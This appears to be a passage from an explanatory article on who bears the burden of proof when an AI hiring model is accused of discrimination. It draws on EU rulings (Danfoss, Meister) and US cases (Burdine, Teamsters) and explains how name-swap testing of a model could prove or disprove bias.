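A real applicant who only wants the court to stop the practice doesn't have to prove that she would have been hired. In the 2025 order, Lin wrote that applicants are injured when they have to compete on unequal terms, whatever their qualifications. They must also intend to apply through Workday again. To claim money, an applicant may have to show more about her own chances. The evidence for that is weaker, because a model's acceptance rates often can't establish what would have happened to one person.

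### Who bears the cost of opacity

When neither side can show why a decision was made, the result of the case depends on who had to prove what. The EU's top court faced this problem in a 1989 case about the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. The company paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage but added individual supplements for things like flexibility and training. Men in the grades at issue earned 6.85 per cent more than women on average, and no employee could tell how the company had set her supplement.

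The court held that an employer whose pay system totally lacks transparency must prove that the system does not discriminate once a woman shows that, across a relatively large number of employees, women earn less on average than men. Otherwise, the women would have no effective way to enforce their right to equal pay. EU law now applies a similar rule more widely. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it.

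A rejected applicant may have trouble getting that far because she rarely has figures for the other applicants. In 2012 the same court ruled on the case of Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. It held that she had no right to see the file of the person who got the job, but that a national court deciding whether to presume discrimination could consider the company's refusal to disclose anything. A court might treat an employer's refusal to let anyone test its model the same way.

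The burden of proof that the *Danfoss* rule places on an employer is much easier to justify for a model than for human staff, because the employer has the means to meet it. An honest employer can have a model tested on a few thousand altered applications, often for a few dollars, but may find it almost impossible to prove that none of twenty recruiters is biased.

American law mostly leaves the burden of proof with the plaintiff. In an ordinary disparate-treatment case, the employer only has to state a lawful reason for its decision, and the plaintiff must prove that the real reason was discrimination. But the Supreme Court said in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) that the stated reason must be clear and reasonably specific. An employer that can say only that the model gave the applicant a score of 52 out of 100 may not meet that standard.

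Plaintiffs get more help in a case about a whole group. Under *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), once a court finds that an employer regularly discriminated, it presumes that each rejected member of the group was a victim, and the employer has to prove otherwise case by case. This would spare applicants much of the difficulty of proving what a model would have done with one application. But most appeals courts don't let a person suing alone use this method, so access to it again depends largely on whether applicants can sue together.

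### Clearing an employer

A test that anyone can repeat can also protect an employer that did nothing wrong. A recruiter accused of bias can only deny it, point to the women he has hired and hope that the jury believes him. An employer with a well-kept model can run the applicant's file again under a range of men's names. Suppose it does so 1,000 times and the model rejects her every time. If $p$ is the true chance of acceptance under a man's name, the largest value that fits this result reasonably well comes from

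$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx 0.003$$

The employer could tell the court, with 95 per cent confidence, that a man's name would have got the woman an interview at most three times in a thousand.

That would not necessarily end the case, because the model may still have marked her down for her sex, but by too little to change the result. If a court accepts that this made sex a motivating factor, the employer has broken the law. But because the employer can prove that it would have rejected her anyway, Title VII bars the court from awarding damages or ordering the employer to hire her. She could still get a declaration that the employer broke the law, an order to fix the model, and her lawyers' fees.

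A test that finds no bias also covers only the details the expert changed in the applications. Workday told HR Dive that its recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" traits such as race and age. A name-swap test could support part of that statement, but an employer accused of age bias would also have to vary the dates on the applications and compare the results for its real applicants.
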